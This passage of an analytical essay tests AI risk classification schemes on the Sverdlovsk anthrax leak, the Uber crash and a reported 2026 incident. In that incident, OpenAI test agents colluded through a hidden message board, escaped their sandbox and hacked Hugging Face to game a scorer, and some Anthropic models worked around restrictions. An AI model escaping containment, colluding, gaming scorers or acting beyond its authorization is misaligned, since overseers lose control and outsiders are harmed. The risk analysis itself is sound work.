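The most useful place to intervene depends on who is intervening. Labeling each event by that place is still the most sensible rule for choosing a category, since the point of classifying risks is usually to reduce them. But people in different positions would have had good reason to choose different categories. The director of Compound 19 could have installed a second barrier but could not have ended the Cold War. The Politburo could have closed the program. A British diplomat in 1971 could have pressed to keep inspections in the draft treaty.

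Cost and feasibility also affect where it is best to intervene. In the worked example, ending the program prevents slightly more leaks than sound filters do, but a filter is far cheaper and does not require a change of national policy. But better filters would not have reduced the danger that the army might one day use its anthrax. The best place to intervene therefore depends on which harm the analyst wants to prevent, and the analyst cannot settle that with a rule for labeling causes.

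The example also counts against the fourth premise. An analyst who knew only that the release was an accident would recommend better containment, which in the example would remove 90% of the risk. A single label can therefore preserve the most useful information. The analyst might also recommend an independent safety inspection, a standard remedy for industrial accidents. But at Compound 19 secrecy would have prevented one, and the program was secret partly because it was illegal.

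The fourth premise is thus strongest where one cause blocks the remedy for another, and weaker where the causes are separate enough for different people to deal with independently.

### The Uber crash

Defenders of the accident, misuse and structure scheme can accept most of this and still deny that it refutes Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who proposed the scheme. They presented structure as a perspective to use alongside the other two. They complained that discussions of accidents and misuse tended to consider only the last step in a causal chain that was often much longer, and they expected to find structural causes behind events that at first looked like plain accidents or misuse. On that reading, the Sverdlovsk case refutes a use of the scheme that they did not intend, and it supports their advice to look further back along the causal chain.

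Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave the example of an Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. They called the crash an accident and used the structural perspective to explain why the engineers had accepted the danger. They pointed to the fear of looking bad next to competitors and to pressure inside the company, where the engineers wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

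The US National Transportation Safety Board finished its inquiry nine months after their article appeared, and its findings complicate their account. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her at various times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path.

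The software recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. By then, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than its design allowed. It also waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had added because it worried about false alarms. The commentators who first blamed the car's vision were therefore partly right. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking installed by Volvo, the car's manufacturer. In a statement attached to the report, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, attributed this to concerns about radar interference. False alarms and interference are engineering reasons, though pressure from competitors and managers may have affected how much weight Uber gave them.

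The NTSB has to name a main cause, as a coder of death certificates does. It determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. She looked down 23 times in the almost three minutes before the crash. The board listed three contributing factors: Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

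Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, calls this choice inexplicable, since the operator had completed the same route 72 times and a loss of vigilance was inevitable. Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). Landsberg wrote that the event "was not an accident" because it was predictable, although the document's cover calls it an accident report.

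The disagreement had little effect on the remedies. The NTSB made six recommendations, to the federal road safety agency, the state of Arizona, an association of motor vehicle administrators and Uber. None was addressed to vehicle operators, although the board had named an operator's failure as the probable cause. The investigators had recorded the other causes and acted on them, so the information needed for prevention was not lost despite the board's label.

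### Bins and perspectives

Whether structure is a category of risk or a perspective on it is still in dispute. Clarke and Whittlestone argue that it is mainly a perspective, since an analyst can examine the incentives behind any risk, including an ordinary accident. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. They suggest asking instead how important structural causes are for a particular risk, and how far changing people's incentives would reduce it. In the worked example of a plant like Compound 19, the answer ranges from 13% to 91%, depending on what one believes about Soviet motives and haste.

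They do allow for a category of risks with structural causes, as long as it can overlap with the others. They put the Uber crash in it and add that the crash could also be "well-described" as an accident. They mistakenly describe the victim as a passenger. A reader objected that the engineers must have realized they were making the car less safe. Clarke agreed and said "can partly be described as an accident" would have been better.

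Clarke had also become more doubtful about the categories themselves. In the same reply, Clarke wrote that harm can come from bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often comes from a complicated mixture of all three. One could call an event an accident if incompetence mostly caused it and misuse if bad intent mostly did, but it was unclear what "mostly" meant. The worked example supports this, since a factor can account for 90% of a risk without being its main cause.

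The structural perspective can become meaningless if every risk counts as structural. In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) treats structural risk as a distinct category but also writes that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. These statements can both be true if the category is limited to risks in which structure matters most, but then the problem with "mostly" returns. Kilian's subdivision of the category is more useful. It includes harmful feedback loops, which would fit the way the Sverdlovsk release led to a new anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk.

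A structural perspective is informative only if analysts using it can also conclude that structure made little difference. Sverdlovsk meets this condition because incentives explain the program's secrecy much better than they explain the failed filtration.

Rough categories can also be useful in practice. Shah and colleagues, including Dafoe, divide the dangers of advanced AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. By misalignment they mean an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. They group risks that call for similar remedies, and state that this is "not a categorization" because the groups overlap and leave gaps. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help copy it out of its developer's computers. They would respond with measures against both misalignment and misuse.

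Used this way, categories divide the work among specialists. A ventilation engineer can use the case to design exhaust filters, and a diplomat can use it to negotiate a treaty. The first three premises are no objection to this practice, because it doesn't require anyone to choose a single cause.

The remaining danger is that each group of specialists will assume another is handling a risk that none of them is handling. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plan because these often need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't easily create. They leave out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering should handle most of them. This division makes sense for a company where engineers can inspect their own systems and outsiders can ask questions, but outsiders could not ask questions at Compound 19.

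## How published typologies would file the release

Researchers have published many other lists of risk categories, which would classify the Sverdlovsk release differently. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes disasters caused by bad luck from those caused by a failure to coordinate. This distinction is especially relevant to a secret arms program.

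Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white or gray, meaning useful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make such devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing forbidden things and no authority can reliably solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely in this condition, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

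"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" sets the threshold for devastation at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In 1979, 15% would have been about 650 million people, roughly ten million times the known death toll in Sverdlovsk. The paper's types therefore apply to the release only by analogy, as descriptions of how people came to take a risk.

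### Bad luck or failure to coordinate

Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability. In Type-1, a destructive technology is so easy to use that a few people with extreme motives will devastate civilization. His example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. In Type-2a, powerful actors such as governments can cause devastation and have incentives to do it, as they might if the side that struck first in a nuclear war could expect to survive. In Type-2b, many people each have a reason to do slight damage that adds up, as in a much worse version of global warming. In Type-0, a technology carries a hidden risk, and its first users destroy civilization without meaning to.

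Only Type-2a and Type-0 could fit, because the Soviet army was neither a small band of extremists nor one of millions of minor polluters. Bostrom separates the two with an episode from nuclear history. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed them. But in 1954 American scientists miscalculated the yield of a bomb test called Castle Bravo. They expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium they had assumed would contribute nothing also reacted. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

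Bostrom then imagines "Castle Bravissimo", in which the atmosphere really could ignite and scientists overlooked this as easily as they overlooked the lithium. That looks like pure bad luck. In another version, the scientists calculated a 1% chance of ending all life, but needed ten more years to be sure. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, might still have gone ahead for fear that Germany would build one first. Bostrom says this version fits Type-2a, even though nobody would have wanted the disaster, because the strategic situation gave the leaders an incentive to take the risk. He reserves Type-0 for cases where the main actors would have gone ahead even with adequate coordination, because they mistakenly believed the benefits outweighed the harms.

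The real Castle Bravo test is a closer parallel to Sverdlovsk than the imagined disaster is. In both cases, a superpower's secret weapons work unintentionally harmed bystanders downwind. The cases differ in what the staff could have known. The physicists did not foresee how the lithium would behave, but anyone who worked with anthrax knew why the exhaust needed a filter.

### Would coordinated powers have gone ahead?

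Applying Bostrom's test to Sverdlovsk requires choosing which decision to test. The larger decision was to keep an offensive program after 1969. If Soviet leaders kept it because they feared American cheating, a ban with inspections that both superpowers trusted would have removed their reason to continue. The release would then resemble the second version of Castle Bravissimo, an accident that happened because rivalry made people accept a danger.

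If the leaders wanted to be the only ones with biological weapons, the result of the test depends on what "adequate coordination" means. They would have refused a voluntary deal and gone ahead, but an authority strong enough to enforce the ban would have stopped them. Bostrom's definition of Type-2a clearly covers this case, because it includes governments that act for gain as well as those that act from fear. One of his examples is a world in which a large nuclear assault would benefit the attacker economically.

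Trust between the superpowers would have taken away the scientists' and officers' best argument for a weapons program without reducing their desire for money and influence. They might have settled for a smaller program or looked for civilian funding sooner.

The evidence suggests that Soviet motives were mixed, so a trusted ban would probably have shrunk the program but might not have ended it. Soviet leaders never had to choose between the program and a verified ban, because the final treaty had no inspections.

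The smaller decision was to run an anthrax plant in a city with so little to keep spores from escaping. Rivalry explains that decision much less well, so coordination with Washington probably would not have changed the filters. The release is still not Type-0, because the danger was known. Bostrom's typology has no type for ordinary carelessness with a known danger. That omission is reasonable because he is looking for technologies that would devastate civilization by default, and more careful staff can prevent a lapse.

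His main remedies are much stronger preventive policing and global governance. The Soviet Union already had extensive preventive policing, and the KGB used its powers to protect the program's secrecy. International inspectors with the right to enter Compound 19 would have been more useful.

### Filing the escape

Most other schemes classify the escape itself in much the same way. Biosecurity specialists commonly sort outbreaks by origin as natural, accidental or deliberate, and Sverdlovsk is accidental. Each of the three labels has had defenders for Sverdlovsk, so the scheme separates the rival explanations of the source well. However, it does not distinguish a weapons plant from a vaccine laboratory, and an outbreak can fit more than one of its categories. The Aralsk smallpox outbreak, if it came from a weapons test, was both deliberate and accidental.

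The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A malfunction is a system failing or behaving in unexpected and harmful ways, which describes the failed filtration reasonably well.

Shah and colleagues' category of mistakes is an even closer match. Their example is an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. In Alibek's account, the night manager at Compound 19 started the machines because the logbook did not mention the missing filter. One remedy Shah and colleagues list is a "shield" that verifies an action is safe. A switch that kept the machines off while the filter was missing would have been such a shield.

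This comparison treats the night manager as the system that made the mistake, but the system could also be the whole compound. Shah and colleagues separate harm caused by circumstances a system did not know about from harm caused by something within the system that its designers would not endorse, which they call misalignment. The compound had come to rely on one set of filters, and that was a fault within the system whatever the night manager knew. Whether it counts as misalignment depends on whether the compound's designers in Moscow would have objected to it.

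Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, sort harms by accountability. Their decision tree has five questions:

1. Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology?
2. Did its creators expect it to have a major impact on society?
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society?
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone?
5. Were they acting for a state?

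If the answer to any of the first four questions is "no", the questions stop there and the case is assigned the type with the same number as that question. The fifth question separates criminal weaponization (Type 5) from state weaponization (Type 6).

Critch and Russell give a lab leak as an example of Type 2, harm from a technology that nobody expected to have a large impact. That description suits a vaccine laboratory better than a weapons plant, because the army expected anthrax to have a large impact, though on an enemy. When the typology's questions are about the plant's effect on Sverdlovsk, the release is Type 2 if the commanders never expected the plant to affect the city, and Type 4, "willful indifference", if they knew about the danger and accepted it. If the questions are about the weapon instead, every answer is yes and the release is Type 6.

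The tree has a place for every case, but Critch and Russell warn that this does not make a taxonomy useful. Sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also cover every case. The release would fall in one category on Meselson's date, 2 April, and in the other on Alibek's, 30 March, but the difference would not help anyone understand it.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Each risk with enough detail is coded separately for the entity that caused it, intent and timing. The Sverdlovsk release would be coded as human and unintentional, and as pre-deployment because the army never used the anthrax in war.

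The intent code is uncertain. Slattery and colleagues define an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so if the commanders expected a leak sooner or later, the release would count as intentional even though nobody wanted it. The timing code groups Sverdlovsk with the 13% of coded risks that arise before deployment, compared with 62% that arise afterwards. Slattery and colleagues warn that too much attention to the later stage could hide dangers in development.

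### Filing the program and the rivalry

The schemes disagree much more about the weapons program. Bengio and colleagues discuss biological weapons under malicious use, so their scheme would put the program there and the leak under malfunctions. Critch and Russell's decision tree would classify the program as state weaponization. The scheme that divides outbreaks into natural, accidental and deliberate has no category for a program until it infects someone.

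Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user causing harm against the developer's intent. This would exclude the Soviet program, because the state was both developer and user, and it wanted the weapons it got. The definition suits a company trying to stop its customers from doing harm, but it leaves out developers who intend harm themselves. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition requires only unethical ends, so it includes the program. Slattery and colleagues warn about this kind of confusion, in which people use one name for different risks or different names for the same risk.

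The rivalry is the hardest part of the case to classify. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" to mean risks from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy, and a single secret plant is almost the opposite of that. They note that the European Union's AI Act uses the same term for risks of large-scale harm. They discuss competition as a pressure on developers to put speed ahead of managing risk, but they don't treat it as a category.

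In addition to the three causal codes, Slattery and colleagues list 24 subdomains. One of these, "competitive dynamics", covers developers or "state-like actors" who rush unsafe systems into use to gain an advantage. This description fits the early Cold War better than the years after 1969, when only the Soviet Union was still racing. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, who do discuss Sverdlovsk, classify it under organizational risks and have a separate category for races.

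| Scheme | The release | The weapons program | The rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, by analogy | Type-2a if fear of the Americans sustained the program; otherwise unclear | Type-2a if the motive was fear or advantage; unclear if it was domestic ambition | Part of the test for Type-2a |
| Natural, accidental, deliberate | Accidental | No category | No category |
| Critch and Russell | Type 2 or Type 4 | Type 6, state weaponization | Type 1, if no single group was accountable |
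| Slattery and colleagues | Human, unintentional, pre-deployment | Human, intentional, pre-deployment | "Competitive dynamics", in a separate list |
| Shah and colleagues | Mistake | No category | Structural risk |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malfunction | Malicious use | No category |

An analyst would find little to dispute in the second column except the state of mind of the Soviet leaders and commanders. The disagreement in the other columns comes mostly from differing definitions, and no document from a Soviet archive would settle it.

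### Bins, labels and dimensions

The schemes also differ in how many answers an analyst may give. With exclusive bins, the analyst puts each event in exactly one category. With multiple labels, the analyst applies every category that fits. With separate dimensions, the analyst answers several questions about the event, with one answer each.

Incidents are easiest to count when each goes into a single category. In one set of labels for 100 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, 72 were probably accidents, 24 were unclear and 4 were "deliberate or expected". But the last category would combine a commander who foresaw a leak with a terrorist who planned one. A single category also leads the reader to only one set of remedies.

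Bengio and colleagues, like Shah and colleagues, allow overlaps, so an analyst using either scheme can attach more than one label to an event. An analyst who labeled Sverdlovsk both "accident" and "misuse" would look for better filters and for ways to enforce the treaty. But with overlaps, the label counts no longer add up to the number of events, and a reader can't tell from the labels which part of the case each one describes. Someone who saw only "accident" and "misuse" might imagine an attack that went wrong. An analyst afraid of leaving something out can also attach every label to every event.

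Separate dimensions avoid some of this, because "unintentional" and "human" answer different questions and cannot compete. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses seven dimensions and lists remedies for many of the possible answers. The Sverdlovsk release would be:

- unintentional, because nobody meant to expose the city;
- a failure of competence, not a dangerous capability working as designed;
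- the work of humans;
- the act of a single agent, if the Soviet state counts as one;
- linear, because the spores followed a path that any engineer could have predicted;
- external in its reach, because most of the victims had no part in the work;
- a first-order effect.

The anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk would be a second-order effect, because it resulted from the response to the first harm. None of the schemes in the table has a separate code for such effects.

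Chin's remedies for unintentional harm include better accountability and analysis of each incident's cause. Chin recommends traditional risk management for linear risks. Both approaches suit the release, although Soviet secrecy prevented any public analysis of the cause. Chin acknowledges that the seven dimensions are not the only possible ones.

Incidents coded on separate dimensions can still be counted, one dimension at a time. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Timeline* applies the codes for entity, intent and timing to reported AI incidents. The share of incidents that people caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and no more than a few percent in any year happened before deployment. The pre-deployment share may be low partly because incidents inside a closed laboratory are easier to hide. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, which describes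 another use of the MIT codes on real incidents, cautions that trends in its data are only illustrative until further work checks the quality of the analysis.

Counting whole combinations of answers is harder. Slattery and colleagues' three codes have three options each, which makes 27 combinations, and Chin's seven dimensions make 192. A collection of 100 incidents would leave at least 92 of Chin's combinations empty, and most of the rest would contain only one or two cases.

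Each dimension also has only a few categories, so a case can still span two of them. Slattery and colleagues put a risk under "Other" if it spans two answers or its source is vague. They coded 21% of risks as "Other" for entity and 25% for timing, and these totals don't separate the mixed cases from the vague ones. Their subdomains overlap in principle, but the coders assigned each risk only to the most relevant one.

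Neither labels nor dimensions show how the causes affected one another, such as how the program's illegality helped keep safety inspectors out of Compound 19. To record these connections, a coder would have to add a sentence alongside the codes.

### Whether coders agree

Counts mean little if two people would code the same event differently. There is little published evidence on how consistently people code AI risks. One reviewer coded each risk in the MIT repository and discussed some of them with the team. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether independent users would reach the same codes. The agreement figures in their paper, 91% and 100%, are for decisions about which documents to include in the review.

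The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more direct test, which compared labels chosen by AI models with labels that human coders had agreed on. The researchers used two measures. The first, the share of incidents on which two raters chose the same category, is easy to understand but can be misleadingly high when one category dominates. For example, two coders who picked labels at random in the proportions from the AI Incident Database (72% accident, 24% unclear and 4% deliberate or expected) would still agree 58% of the time, because 0.72² + 0.24² + 0.04² is about 0.58.

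Statisticians correct for this with kappa, the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the two coders agreed on 80% of incidents, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or just over 0.5. The MIT team's second measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. On a four-point severity scale, a disagreement between 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as one between 2 and 3.

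The weighted version needs categories with a natural order, so it suits the legal scale of intent, recklessness and negligence but not accident, misuse and structure. If one coder called the commanders of Compound 19 negligent and another called them reckless, they would be only one step apart on the legal scale, which fairly reflects how far the evidence leaves the question open.

Adding dimensions gives coders more chances to differ. If two people agree 90% of the time on each dimension, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all three of the MIT codes 73% of the time and on all seven of Chin's only 48% of the time. Coders could disagree, for instance, about reach. Chin codes attacks with biological and similar weapons as "internalized", meaning that the harm falls mostly on those directly involved, and uses as a precedent the American anthrax letters of 2001, which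 killed five people and sickened 17 others. Another coder might well consider those victims outsiders, like the residents of Sverdlovsk.

Coders can also agree because they all rely on the same bad evidence. A panel using the autopsy data Soviet physicians presented in 1988 might have unanimously concluded that the outbreak was natural.

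## Accidents inside AI laboratories under national-security pressure

Researchers wrote most of these schemes for artificial intelligence, and we can test them on an incident that began at an AI laboratory in July 2026. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The break-in injured nobody, but as at Sverdlovsk, something dangerous got out of a place meant to contain it after people inside had seen signs of trouble.

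### The break-in

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first detailed account, on 21 July, that it ran this test with some of its usual safeguards switched off. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, also took part.

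The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to message one another through a shared software service, and then to reach the internet. Between 10 and 13 July they used exposed passwords and previously unknown software flaws to take over parts of Hugging Face's systems, and copied some private data and code.

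METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to OpenAI's offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

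OpenAI had several chances to stop it. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. OpenAI's technical report records that the on-call staff advised against stopping the run because they considered a stop unnecessary. A week later the agents' traffic knocked out the shared service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day the agents had built a new message board.

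According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage did not know that the message board existed. In Alibek's story of the missing filter, information also failed to reach the person who needed it. The evidence is much better for the OpenAI case, because the company published a dated record of its own mistakes within two months.

### What OpenAI, METR and California call it

OpenAI's technical report describes the agents' actions as "unintended" and as a byproduct of their attempts to solve the test. OpenAI's blog post calls the episode a "warning shot" and refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed". These descriptions present the episode as an accident, though OpenAI admits in the same documents that it left safeguards off and responded too slowly.

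Wijk and colleagues concentrated on the agents because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the quality of its safeguards. They found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on tasks that could not be solved. This corrected OpenAI's statement in July that the agents broke in to steal the test's answers. OpenAI's scorer did not make the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

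California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on 16 November. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as calling the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. He also called it one of 80 known incidents, but that number is hard to weigh without knowing how serious the others were. The suit alleges that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance and its safety promises are deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI's spokesman replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem and that the state appears to be singling out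 one of them.

All three had reasons to describe the event as they did. Calling it an accident common to the whole industry is less damaging to OpenAI than calling it a foreseeable result of the company's own choices. California's case is stronger if OpenAI knew the danger. METR needs laboratories to keep giving it access, and Wijk and colleagues disclosed that this concern had affected some of their judgment calls in drafting, though they stood by their conclusions. As with Sverdlovsk in the 1980s, the choice of label has consequences for whoever makes it, but outsiders can now check the competing accounts against a substantial published record.

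### Sorting the break-in

The break-in was an accident if "accident" means only that nobody in charge intended the harm. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack another company.

It was probably also negligent, and the best evidence comes from OpenAI. The company already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags misbehavior, but it did not run this software on these tests. OpenAI later found that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had a reason to switch off safeguards that make a model refuse to hack, because they would have hidden the ability it wanted to measure. That reason does not apply to monitoring, which does not have to make a model less capable.

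*It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office, goes further and accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing and testing models without adequate safeguards, which suggests recklessness. The decision of 27 June partly supports this, because responders had already connected the suspicious activity with the test. But they had seen agents probing OpenAI's own network, which doesn't show that they expected an attack on another company. A court can investigate this by examining internal messages and questioning witnesses under oath, which nobody has been able to do with the commanders of Compound 19.

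The break-in also comes closer than the missing filter to a normal accident in Perrow's sense. Several factors combined in a way OpenAI's staff had not foreseen: impossible tasks, a model trained to persist and collaborate, a service shared by many agents, and unknown software flaws. However, Perrow's normal accidents also unfold too quickly for anyone to intervene, but OpenAI had about six weeks between the first sighting in May and the attack.

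Misuse is harder to establish. OpenAI was deliberately testing a dangerous ability, as the Soviet army deliberately made anthrax, but testing a model's hacking skill is legal and helps defenders prepare. No treaty banned the testing, and the company did not plan to attack Hugging Face. If California proves that OpenAI knowingly endangered the public for growth, one could call that an unethical purpose and also classify the case as misuse. Recklessness would still describe it better, because the harm did not advance the company's aims.

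The structural explanation depends on why the monitors were off. OpenAI wrote in July that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity", and it later paused some training and delayed its largest planned run. This is evidence that safety measures can slow the company down, but not that a wish for speed was why nobody had applied the monitors to these tests. The case also does not meet the definition of structural risk in Shah and colleagues' plan, because OpenAI could have prevented the break-in on its own.

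In the same month, Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. Similar incidents at different laboratories do not by themselves support the structural explanation, because similar technology and training methods can cause the same accident without competition. To show that competition mattered, investigators would need more specific evidence, such as a manager's decision to postpone monitoring so that a test could finish before a rival's release.

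### Whether goal-seeking needs a fourth category

The spores at Compound 19 drifted with the air, so an engineer designing an exhaust filter could assume that they would not search for a gap. Nobody can safely assume this about a capable agent. OpenAI's agents looked for a way out, and when the company repaired the service they had been abusing, they found another route within about a day. This difference supports a separate category for harm that comes from a system's own pursuit of a goal.

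Shah and colleagues already have a category, misalignment, for cases where a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Much of the agents' written reasoning fits that description. One agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". Another hesitated to do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", then went ahead after a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Wijk and colleagues examined 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% soon joined in, though a few refused.

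The agents' written reasoning is a kind of evidence that the Sverdlovsk case lacks, but it needs careful interpretation. A model's written reasoning is not a perfect record of what produced its behavior, and words such as "know" may mean less for a model than for a person. Still, the agents wrote that the attack was out of bounds and then carried it out, so Shah and colleagues' category of mistakes, which are made in ignorance, fits poorly.

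A reader of one investigator's essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence suggested a simpler explanation, that the system may just have been trying very hard to complete its task and secret communication was useful for that. OpenAI's data support this. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. On this view, the agents had no hostile purpose, and the fault lay in what people had trained and asked them to do.

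That account explains where the agents' goals came from, but the goals still affected what happened next. A laboratory that treated the break-in only as a containment failure would respond by strengthening containment. OpenAI did this, and it also began training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents. A fourth category is useful because it draws attention to this kind of training, which would make no sense as a remedy for anthrax.

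The category of misalignment could also become an excuse. Wells (2026) quotes Bonta in the Wall Street Journal report *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*: "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." He is right that OpenAI is responsible, because it chose the training, the test and the safeguards. "Misalignment" can describe how the harm happened without settling who should be held liable for it. The break-in was both an accident from OpenAI's point of view and a case of misalignment, so it straddles the two categories. At Sverdlovsk, by contrast, the accident happened inside a program of deliberate misuse.

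### Milder cases at Anthropic

Anthropic's incidents are easier to classify one at a time than as a group. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company attributes its July cases to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left a test environment connected to the internet. The misunderstanding was a human error, although the models then used the connection.

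On 9 October Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most of these cases, a model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

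In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police called it "unacceptable" that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report the incident. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so this sort of behavior does not require a company's most powerful system.

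These cases fit "accident" and, more loosely, "misalignment", since a tip that lands in a spam folder does very little harm. The police complaint was mainly about the delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also reports finding badly configured test environments that models had made use of, none of which led to a compromise of outside systems. A laboratory has to look for such events to know about them, so Anthropic could have counted fewer by searching less carefully.

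### How much pressure comes from the state

The US government describes AI as a race with China. The White House titled its July 2025 policy plan *Winning the Race* and called victory imperative. That summer the Defense Department agreed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. These contracts give the laboratories a military customer, but they are a modest source of income for companies with yearly revenues in the billions.

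In early 2026 the Defense Department insisted that Anthropic allow the military to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the department responded by labeling it a supply-chain risk. The pressure was serious, but it concerned how the military could use a finished model and is not evidence that officials wanted less careful testing.

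The published accounts don't connect the Hugging Face break-in with a government demand. OpenAI says the test was preparation for releasing models safely, and Bonta blames growth and rapid development, which are commercial motives. National rivalry could still have contributed indirectly, for instance by discouraging Congress from regulating the companies. The race model described earlier works the same way whether the rival is a company or a country, but the remedies differ. A national regulator could hold OpenAI and Anthropic to the same rules, whereas a race with China would require an agreement between governments.

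In December 2026 the state appeared to push in the opposite direction. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of that report, says the agency also wanted to limit future work to a small team that would coordinate with it. The Financial Times attributed the alarm to unpublished findings by the two companies, which suggested that today's encryption might fail sooner than expected.

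It is still unclear exactly what the NSA asked for. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to their findings but did not announce a pause. The next day, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likened the agency's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime". By 8 December the agency was denying that it was slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

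If the Times report is right, national-security pressure can make a laboratory more cautious. No one is known to have asked Compound 19 to slow down to protect people living nearby. But the NSA breaks foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so the same request could have come from a wish to keep a new codebreaking method for itself. The reported arrangement would also leave fewer people able to notice a problem. Even if its purpose is restraint, a small team answering to an intelligence agency is closer to Soviet practice than anything in the Hugging Face case.

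### Who could find out

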